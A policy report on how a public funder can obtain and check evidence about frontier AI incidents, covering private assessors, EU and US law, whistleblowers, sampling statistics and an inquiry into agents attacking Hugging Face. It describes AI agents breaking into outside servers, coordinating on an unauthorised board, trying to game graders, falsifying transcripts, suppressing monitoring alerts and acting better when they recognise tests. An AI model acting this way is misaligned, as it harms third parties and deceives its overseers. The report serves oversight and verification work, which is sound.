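A paid assessor may soften a report to win the next contract. An unpaid one also needs the developer's goodwill, because it can't do the next assessment without an invitation. NPR found that evaluators face both an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. METR refuses a fee, which partly addresses the risk of conflicts of interest but leaves it exposed to the imbalance of power. Needing tokens adds to that exposure, because an evaluator that runs out of them has to stop testing.

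A public funder could easily afford to replace OpenAI's payment to Apollo. If a person-year costs £200,000 including overheads, an assessment by six people over four months (two person-years) costs £400,000, slightly less than the average grant from the Alignment Project. The funder would then decide whether to pay Apollo again, but OpenAI would still decide whether to give Apollo further access. Public money would therefore help most if OpenAI also committed in advance to several rounds of access.

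### Access is not evidence

An assessor can have generous access and still produce little evidence. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, made this distinction less than two weeks after Altman's promise and asks how to make sure the results of such access are useful. One example is Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Permission to read the records does not make the claim more likely to be true. To support it, Apollo has to say what would count as an attempt, search in a way that would probably find one, and show readers enough to judge the search.

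The six people doing the search have about 510 working days between them in four months. If they did nothing but read, at 100 records a day, they would get through 51,000. If models attempted subversion once in every million runs, a billion runs would contain about a thousand attempts, but a random sample of 51,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including one. Assessors therefore depend on software to choose what they read, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did when they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. A report should give the software's error rate and the number of records it covered.

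Time also limits what an assessor can establish. In a post of 1 October, Apollo argued that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify the claims in a developer's *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A summary of the post appears beside Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Four months is a long visit by the field's standards, but OpenAI may begin training its next model the week after Apollo leaves.

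### What reaches a public funder

A public funder benefits from these arrangements even if it has no part in them, because specialists it could not easily hire will examine records that its own staff may never see, at no cost to the funder. Private assessors are also a partial backup if a government institute loses its access, as AISI briefly did in September.

A funder may receive only the published report. OpenAI says that the safety and security committee of its foundation's board will see the full reports and can question the assessors directly. A department may learn from the public version that Apollo found no sign of subversion, that OpenAI removed four passages, and that OpenAI refused to confirm one statement. The department can't ask to see those passages or get the underlying data. It may also struggle to compare OpenAI with another developer, whose assessors worked under different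 terms.

The assessors may also not have tested for the behaviour the department needs to know about. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was looking for a figure that OpenAI had requested. Apollo looks for models that covertly work against their developer, and an agent that goes too far to finish its assigned task might not count. A department could therefore read a favourable report from Apollo and still not know how often OpenAI's agents enter other people's servers.

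Before an assessment starts, a department could ask OpenAI to let Apollo send AISI the full report in confidence, which would require no extra work because the board committee gets it anyway. The department could also propose one or two questions for the assessors, such as how many attempts at unauthorised access they came across while looking for subversion. If the department is paying the assessor, it should make both requests conditions of the grant and require the assessor to disclose any refusal by the developer.

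Apollo also advises on policy. Because of growing interest from the US government, it planned to open an office in Washington in June 2026 and to work on subjects including government purchasing of AI. Its staff may by then know things about OpenAI that they have agreed not to disclose. An official who asks Apollo whether to buy an OpenAI product should first ask what Apollo's agreement with OpenAI prevents it from saying.

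## Information that the law can compel

A developer can decline a research contract or end an access agreement, but it can't opt out of a legal duty. Suppose a department proposes the access study and the developer refuses. Without a law, the department learns nothing and the developer loses a small fee. If a regulator can demand the records, refusing doesn't keep them from the government, so the developer may prefer a study whose design it can influence.

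A regulator's power to compel information from developers helps a funder only if the regulator uses it and is allowed to share what it learns, because the regulator and the funder are usually separate bodies.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers so far to compel information. These powers took effect for providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and work in steps.

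1. Articles 53 and 55 create the records. Every provider must keep technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can request this documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
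3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to fix a problem, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can incur a fine for refusing information or access as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

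The fine matters because a safety contract is too small to deter a false report. The large developer in the earlier example stood to gain £50 million from a false report, so the department needed a 98% chance of catching it. If that developer has a turnover of £20 billion and risks the maximum fine of £600 million, the required chance drops to about 8%. With a tenth of the maximum fine, it would be about 45%. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

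The Commission can demand information to judge compliance, but it can't order a developer to do a new study purely for research. It should therefore ask how the developer searched its logs as well as how many incidents it found.

The other limit concerns unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to deal with risks that "may stem from the development" of those models. A company could rely on Article 2 and the Commission on Article 55, and no court has yet decided which prevails. This matters to a funder because the Medicare agent was an unreleased model.

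### The first requests

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access and information. In May, OpenAI offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, both companies told the Commission privately about their models' attacks on other organisations before telling the public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

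The AI Office then decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, without naming them (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that the Commission had sent questions on safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models and questions on copyright to about twenty companies. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She added that the Commission had sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną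 inteligencją*.

It is less clear whether these letters were legally binding. Mondaq says they were and dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, so he is probably right about the date and the title. Under the AI Office's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 contains no such option for models. The Commission could prevent disputes about whether companies must reply by choosing a different title.

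Little is publicly known about the replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission apparently still lacked a full count of incidents three months after its first letters.

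It also cannot easily check the count it gets. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked for staff and tools to verify those claims, and for the Commission to proceed to evaluations and fines if necessary. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, but it has not announced an evaluation under Article 92.

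A research funder has no automatic right to the replies. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission can show material to experts it appoints for an evaluation and exchange it with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality arrangement. A funder that is not a regulator, such as AISI, doesn't clearly qualify. A funder could still ask the Commission for statistics that don't identify a company, such as how many of the ten developers search all their training runs for incidents.

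### State laws in the US

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but three states have laws that mainly require developers to report to the state. A research funder gets less information from these laws than the reporting duties might suggest.

| Law | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | What a research funder can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | The public gets the framework; the Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | The state may pass incident reports to federal agencies. Others get an annual summary without company names |
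| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The framework and the office's annual report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual independent audit from 2028, as well as a framework and incident reports | The auditor sees the underlying records | The parts of the audit that become public |

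CAISI could therefore receive a Californian incident report, but AISI would get it only if CAISI shared it. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably meet neither test, and an access study based on these reports would miss most of the incidents it was meant to count.

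The penalties are also small. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

Illinois's audits could be more useful, because an auditor can compare what a company reported with its internal records. But an audit tests whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention unauthorised access during training, the auditor may have no reason to look for it. California added two laws on auditing in September, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent assessors but doesn't make developers hire one. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors before 2029, with rules on independence and record-keeping.

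### AISI has no power to compel

AISI can't demand a model or a document from anyone. Ministers set it up inside a department without an act of Parliament, and the government paper that introduced it in 2023 said it was not a regulator. British regulators can demand information within their own fields. The Information Commissioner, for instance, can do so when personal data is involved, but has no general right to inspect AI safety records.

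Yet AISI had already tested Mythos by May, when the Commission was still meeting with Anthropic, The Decoder reported. An institute with skilled staff and a good relationship with the developer can evidently get access that a future regulator can't. But when AISI lost access to new American models in September, it had no legal means of getting it back.

### Employees as a source

Employees know things that never appear in a company's reports, and a regulator can learn them if the law protects the people who speak. The AI Office has opened an anonymous inbox for people who work with model providers. Help Net Security explains that people who use it can track their submissions and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. An engineer could tell the Office which logs to ask for, and the Office could then demand them under Article 91 without mentioning the engineer.

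SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. An official at CAISI is arguably a federal authority, but the law does not protect reports to an official at AISI or a researcher at a non-profit.

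This gap became important around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as accusing him of leaking the company's intellectual property,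 which he denies. Wang said the dismissals would frighten the remaining colleagues.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denies that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns, and says it has never fired anyone for that.

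No court or outside investigator has decided who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers can't prove a motive from a conversation that nobody wrote down. They had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November. Whoever is right, other employees may become more cautious. An engineer who isn't sure which conversations with an assessor are allowed will probably say less, and an assessor who relies on interviews will then find less.

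A contract that lets named staff talk to officials privately can reduce the uncertainty by also listing the subjects they may discuss. It should also require the developer to give written reasons to an agreed third party before disciplining any of them over those conversations. Britain protects workers who report wrongdoing to bodies on an official list, and ministers should make sure AISI is on it.

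### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Bonta did not rely mainly on the state's new AI law.

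California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The state also alleges in its complaint that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been open about them, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

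Some of the facts behind them come from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", quoted in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), which could give the impression of 80 similar attacks. OpenAI had also disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

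OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Even if this is true, the court would still have to decide whether its earlier safeguards were adequate.

The state wants an order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from unlawful conduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, so the order matters much more. The evidence might be the most useful result for a funder. The attorney general had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in October, and each side in a lawsuit can normally demand documents from the other. A trial could make some of these documents public, but probably years after the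 models they describe have gone out of use.

### Two proposals for a federal law

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal regulation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build on the three state laws and make CAISI the main federal institution.

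| | ARI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines developers | Government examiners from the start, perhaps with accredited private firms later | CAISI before a public release, and private assessors that CAISI certifies |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, in an emergency, for 72 hours unless the government asks a court for longer | None; CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides |
| What developers report | Safety incidents, and confidential quarterly figures on how far AI has automated their research | Critical incidents involving deployed models, and measures of AI speeding up its own development |
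| State laws | States may set stricter rules | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks |

Under ARI's plan, the government would learn more about work inside the companies. Examiners would supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, and the rules would cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's reporting duty covers "deployed models", which might exclude an experimental agent like the one in the Medicare breach.

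ARI also addresses the risk that penalties discourage companies from looking for problems. It would penalize a developer for knowingly making a false statement or failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. A developer could correct its own filing errors in good faith without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticises OpenAI's plan provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Her main worry is that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them, and neither set of rules would work in the meantime. She notes that the federal government still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports.

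Khan also objects to a rule that lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline for testing it. For example, if CAISI had two teams and each test took six weeks, it could test about 17 models a year. If developers submitted 25, they could release the other eight untested without breaking the rule. She suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead.

Her most important point for a research funder is that even a neutral law would depend on the industry's idea of what counts as dangerous. CAISI would write the methods for tracking how fast AI is improving itself, but developers would help design them and supply the figures. She would let companies contribute but leave the final wording to CAISI. She adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors may be quicker to set up than a private industry of auditors paid by the companies they audit.

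Her criticisms are persuasive, though some apply to ARI too. ARI's approach also needs skilled examiners, and CAISI has had trouble keeping even a director. ARI expects that the government will have too few staff to examine every developer continuously. OpenAI's position has also changed since June. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that in September OpenAI said voluntary commitments were no longer enough and backed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against.

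### Should the funder also be the regulator?

OpenAI's plan would have CAISI test models, certify assessors and give grants to organisations that develop tests. Khan warns that a grant-maker influences which methods survive, and could quietly favour those industry likes. ARI leaves open whether one authority or several should regulate, and says little about who should fund research.

The best argument for keeping the two apart is that people are more candid with someone who can't punish them. In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes and near misses, but it soon accepted that they would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that licensed them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, with FAA funding. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally doesn't use the reports to punish anyone unless they involve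 a crime or an accident. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

The scheme is good at finding hazards but can't measure how common they are, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. It therefore can't supply the rate that the access study needs. An incident in a developer's training run may also leave no trace outside the company, whereas a pilot's near miss may have been seen by other pilots and controllers or recorded by radar.

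Evidence from AI is mixed. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos before it gave the Commission any access, which fits the argument about candour, but AISI also had more experience of testing models and closer ties with the company than the Commission did. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about their incidents just before its powers took effect, so a regulator's power can also encourage disclosure. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could now make companies warier, because the attorney general used the company's count of its own failures, which it had given the state, in his public case against it.

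Sharing information has advantages for funders and regulators. If a developer told a research funder that it had 80 incidents and a regulator that it had 12, officials would notice the discrepancy only if they compared the figures. A funder's scientists can also tell a regulator which records to demand. A funder that learned of an imminent danger to a hospital would struggle to justify keeping it secret to protect its relationship with the developer.

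The funder and the regulator should probably be separate bodies, with a written rule about what information they share. The rule should require the funder to tell the regulator about any imminent danger and any sign that a developer has given the regulator false information. The funder should keep other unpublished material to itself until the agreed publication date. In return, the regulator should give the funder counts of incidents and descriptions of how developers searched for them, without trade secrets. In the EU, this may require a change to the confidentiality rules.

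The developer should see the rule before it signs anything, because otherwise its staff will assume that everything they say reaches the regulator. The rule should also adopt ARI's protection for truthful disclosure, but only for the act of disclosing. A developer that tells a funder about a break-in should not be immune if the server's owner later reports the same break-in to the regulator.

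## Checking whether the research is right

A department that has obtained a developer's report still has to check whether it is right. The British defence ministry once bought a safety study of an aircraft from its manufacturer, and had an independent adviser to help judge the work. Neither the ministry's team nor the adviser read the reports properly. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

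### The Nimrod safety case

Fuel had reached a hot pipe in the lower fuselage, most probably after an overflow during refuelling in the air. The pipe dated from about 1969 and the refuelling equipment from about 1989, so the danger had existed for many years. New rules in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, and a careful safety case would have found the danger.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames three organisations. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately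 did not disclose how much remained.

The ministry's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It accepted the work, then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated this one "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, never clarified its role. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

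Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that the handover took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". BAE Systems had taken four years to produce the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The crews and engineers who operated the Nimrods had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

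An official who knew nothing about aircraft fuel systems could have seen that something was wrong by counting the hazards marked "Open" in the list. Haddon-Cave's explanation is that everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. Having an adviser probably made this worse, since each party could assume that another had read it.

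He found the same weakness in military safety cases generally. Auditors tended to check that people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the conclusions were true. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard much the same about railway audits. He wanted the ministry to bring safety cases in-house and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that none existed. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010, but it refused to change the name, according to the authority's slides, UK MAA (2014).

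A department can't do all the work on a safety case for an unreleased AI model in-house, because the developer has the model and the people who know it. But it can copy two other remedies, which American agencies developed for work they couldn't do themselves.

### Records that an inspector can follow

BAE's reports at least marked which hazards were still open. In the 1970s, American regulators discovered that a laboratory had invented some of its results.

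Industrial Bio-Test, a company in Illinois, tested drugs, pesticides and household chemicals on animals for the manufacturers. It did perhaps a third of such work in the United States. Regulators normally saw only the finished reports. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doubted a rat study of an arthritis drug and went to inspect the laboratory's records. He and other inspectors found made-up measurements and records that listed animals as dead and later as alive. In one room, which staff called "the swamp", a faulty watering system had drowned many of the rats. Regulators rejected about 70% of the 867 Industrial Bio-Test studies they audited, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of the company's former officials of fraud.

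The FDA responded with rules known as *good laboratory practice*, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory must write a plan for each study before starting it and put one named scientist in charge. Staff record, sign and date each measurement as they make it. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. A quality assurance unit, whose members do not work on the study, inspects it and reports to management. The laboratory keeps the raw data for years, and FDA inspectors can compare them with the final report. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study.

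Even a department that knows nothing about AI could disregard any figure in a safety report if the developer would not let an inspector see the underlying records, just as a tax office ignores an expense without a receipt.

Good records do not make up for a badly designed study, though. In 2009 a group of academic scientists led by John Peterson Myers complained that regulators were relying on industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, because those studies followed good laboratory practice. In the group's view, the studies used old methods that were not sensitive enough to detect the harm. An AI developer could likewise keep perfect logs of a test its model was unlikely to fail.

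### Tests that the researchers cannot see

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, dealt with weak tests by taking control of testing away from the researchers. Its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, paid several teams to write software that could detect *trojans*, hidden faults that somebody plants in a model during training. For example, a model that classifies road signs might work normally but classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

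It paid other organisations, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test that software. The testers trained large sets of models and planted trojans in about half of them. They gave the researchers some of these models to practise on, labelled to show which had trojans, and kept the rest secret. The researchers then sent in their software, and NIST used its own computers to run it on the secret models and returned a score. The testers changed the kinds of model and trojan from one round to the next, so that a team could not succeed for long by learning patterns specific to one test set.

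Even a secret test can mislead if researchers can take it many times. Suppose a team submits 50 versions of detection software that is no better than tossing a coin, and the testers run each on 100 secret models. There is about a 76% chance that at least one version will get 60 or more right, and the team could then present that version as a modest success. To prevent this, the testers need a second secret set of models that they use only once.

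TrojAI's testers also knew which models contained trojans, because they had put them there. A safety funder lacks this advantage because nobody knows how often a frontier developer's agents exceed their authorised access. Planting incidents in the developer's logs would give a department at least some cases where it knows the right answer.

### A procedure for an AI safety result

Suppose a developer reports that its agents rarely exceed their authorised access. The department could check this as follows.

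1. **Fix the claim in advance.** "Rarely" could survive almost any evidence. Using the chief scientist's narrower question, the claim might instead be that fewer than one in 1,000 training runs between January and June included an unauthorised attempt. Both sides agree on what counts as an attempt and which result would refute the claim, before anyone looks at the sample.
2. **Obtain the raw outputs.** The checkers need each agent's commands, the replies it received and its written reasoning. They should classify the runs before they see how the developer classified them, because a reader who knows that a run is officially harmless will tend to agree.
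3. **Re-run a sample.** A model can act differently each time, so the checkers compare rates and do not expect identical answers. If the true rate is one in 1,000, then 3,000 repeated runs should produce about three incidents. Eight or more would happen by luck only about 1% of the time.
4. **Test on unseen cases.** The department builds tasks that the developer has never seen, such as a simulated health agency with an exposed access key. If the tests run on the developer's computers, its staff may be able to read them, so the department should treat each task as public once it has used it.
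5. **Commission an opposing team.** This team gets the same records and the job of proving the claim wrong. As in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, it should gain from finding a danger.
6. **Report what nobody could check.** The first page should give the number of runs that were missing, unreadable or off limits, with the reason for each gap. The official who accepts the report should sign to say that they have read it. The Nimrod project team and QinetiQ would both have had to lie to sign such a statement.

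A department short of money should keep the first and last steps, which cost almost nothing, and save money by repeating fewer runs. It should not drop the opposing team just because the earlier steps went well. The developer may have defined the claim too narrowly from the start.

### How many runs to read

If a behaviour occurs in a proportion p of runs, and somebody examines n runs at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is

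1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single run does not show the behaviour, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that none of the n runs does. If a behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000 on average, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% in 1,000 runs and 95% in 3,000.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of a case in 300 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
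| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If a reviewer finds no problems in a sample of n runs, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any problem rate above about 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in a million, they would have to examine about three million runs.

The formula gives the chance that the sample contains an incident, but a reader may still overlook it. If readers recognise only 60% of incidents, the chance of finding at least one in 3,000 runs drops from 95% to 83%, and they would need to read 5,000 runs to get back to 95%.

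A strict test can also be unfair to the developer. Suppose the claim that incidents occur in fewer than one in 1,000 runs passes only if 3,000 runs contain no incident. A developer whose true rate is one in 2,000 would fail this test 78% of the time, even though its claim is true. With 20,000 runs and a limit of 12 incidents, the same developer would pass about 79% of the time, and one whose rate was exactly one in 1,000 would pass only about 4% of the time. The developer therefore has its own reason to support a larger sample.

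The formula assumes that runs are independent, but AI agents' runs often aren't. Suppose a developer ran 100 equally large training jobs in six months, and all the incidents happened in one job, where one run in ten went wrong. The overall rate is still one in 1,000. If the department picks 30 jobs at random and reads 100 runs from each, it has a 30% chance of including the bad job. Reading 30 runs from every job takes the same amount of reading and gives it a 96% chance of finding an incident.

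### When the developer picks the sample

The arithmetic doesn't hold if the developer chooses which runs the department sees, and this can happen without dishonesty. An engineer might leave out runs that set off a security alert because the security team is still dealing with them. If 90% of the incidents had set off alerts, the rate among the remaining runs would be about one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. Without the department knowing, its chance of finding an incident in 3,000 runs would fall from 95% to 26%.

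To prevent this, the developer should first hand over a numbered list of every run, with a cryptographic hash of the list. The department then draws random numbers and asks for the runs with those numbers. If the developer can't produce one of them, the department counts it as missing and does not accept a substitute.

That still leaves any runs missing from the list. The department can look for them by comparing the list with a record that somebody else made, such as computing bills or the logs of outside servers. If 5% of runs were missing, tracing 100 random entries from the outside logs would give the department a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of them. This check takes little work, but it covers only the kinds of run that leave a trace elsewhere.

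### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test causes the same problem as a developer that picks the sample. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, a bad behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 real runs will occur about once in 10,000 tests. The chance of seeing it in 3,000 tests is again 26%. If the model recognises every test, running more tests won't reveal the behaviour.

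Models can tell to some extent whether they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. Because the models were asked to look for tests, the result doesn't show that they noticed them without prompting or changed their behaviour as a result.

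The access study can best avoid the problem of models recognising tests by using records of real training runs, where the agents' honesty was not being tested. Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic, for example by copying files and interruptions from real work. They can count the remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but this count is only a minimum because a model may notice a test without writing it down. Evaluators should report the count and whether the model behaved differently when it made such remarks. If it did, the department should not treat its good behaviour in the other tests as typical.

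### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Outside investigators ran into most of these problems in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found inside OpenAI. Their investigation was separate from METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, which took place at about the same time.

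They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be hacked in the specified way, and agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading software worked. They believed it would read their transcripts and reject a stolen answer, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Many agents wrote that the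 attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

The investigators' first set of transcripts shows how a sample can mislead. OpenAI had found about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a further 1,196, which overlapped with the first set and came from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although many transcripts lacked small parts. They revised their report substantially as the data improved. A department that received the first version would have had a poorer account, with no obvious reason to doubt it.

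The records were not entirely reliable. Some agents had worked out how to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The faked entries that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Good laboratory practice assumes that the subjects of an experiment can't edit its records. Because AI agents may be able to, the department needs a second record, which the agents can't access, to compare with the transcripts.

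Three people could not have read all the material. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or some 65,000 hours in total. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the AI summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials and disguised what it was doing.

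GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed one. A department should have a model from a different company repeat at least part of such an analysis, although the two models may miss some of the same things.

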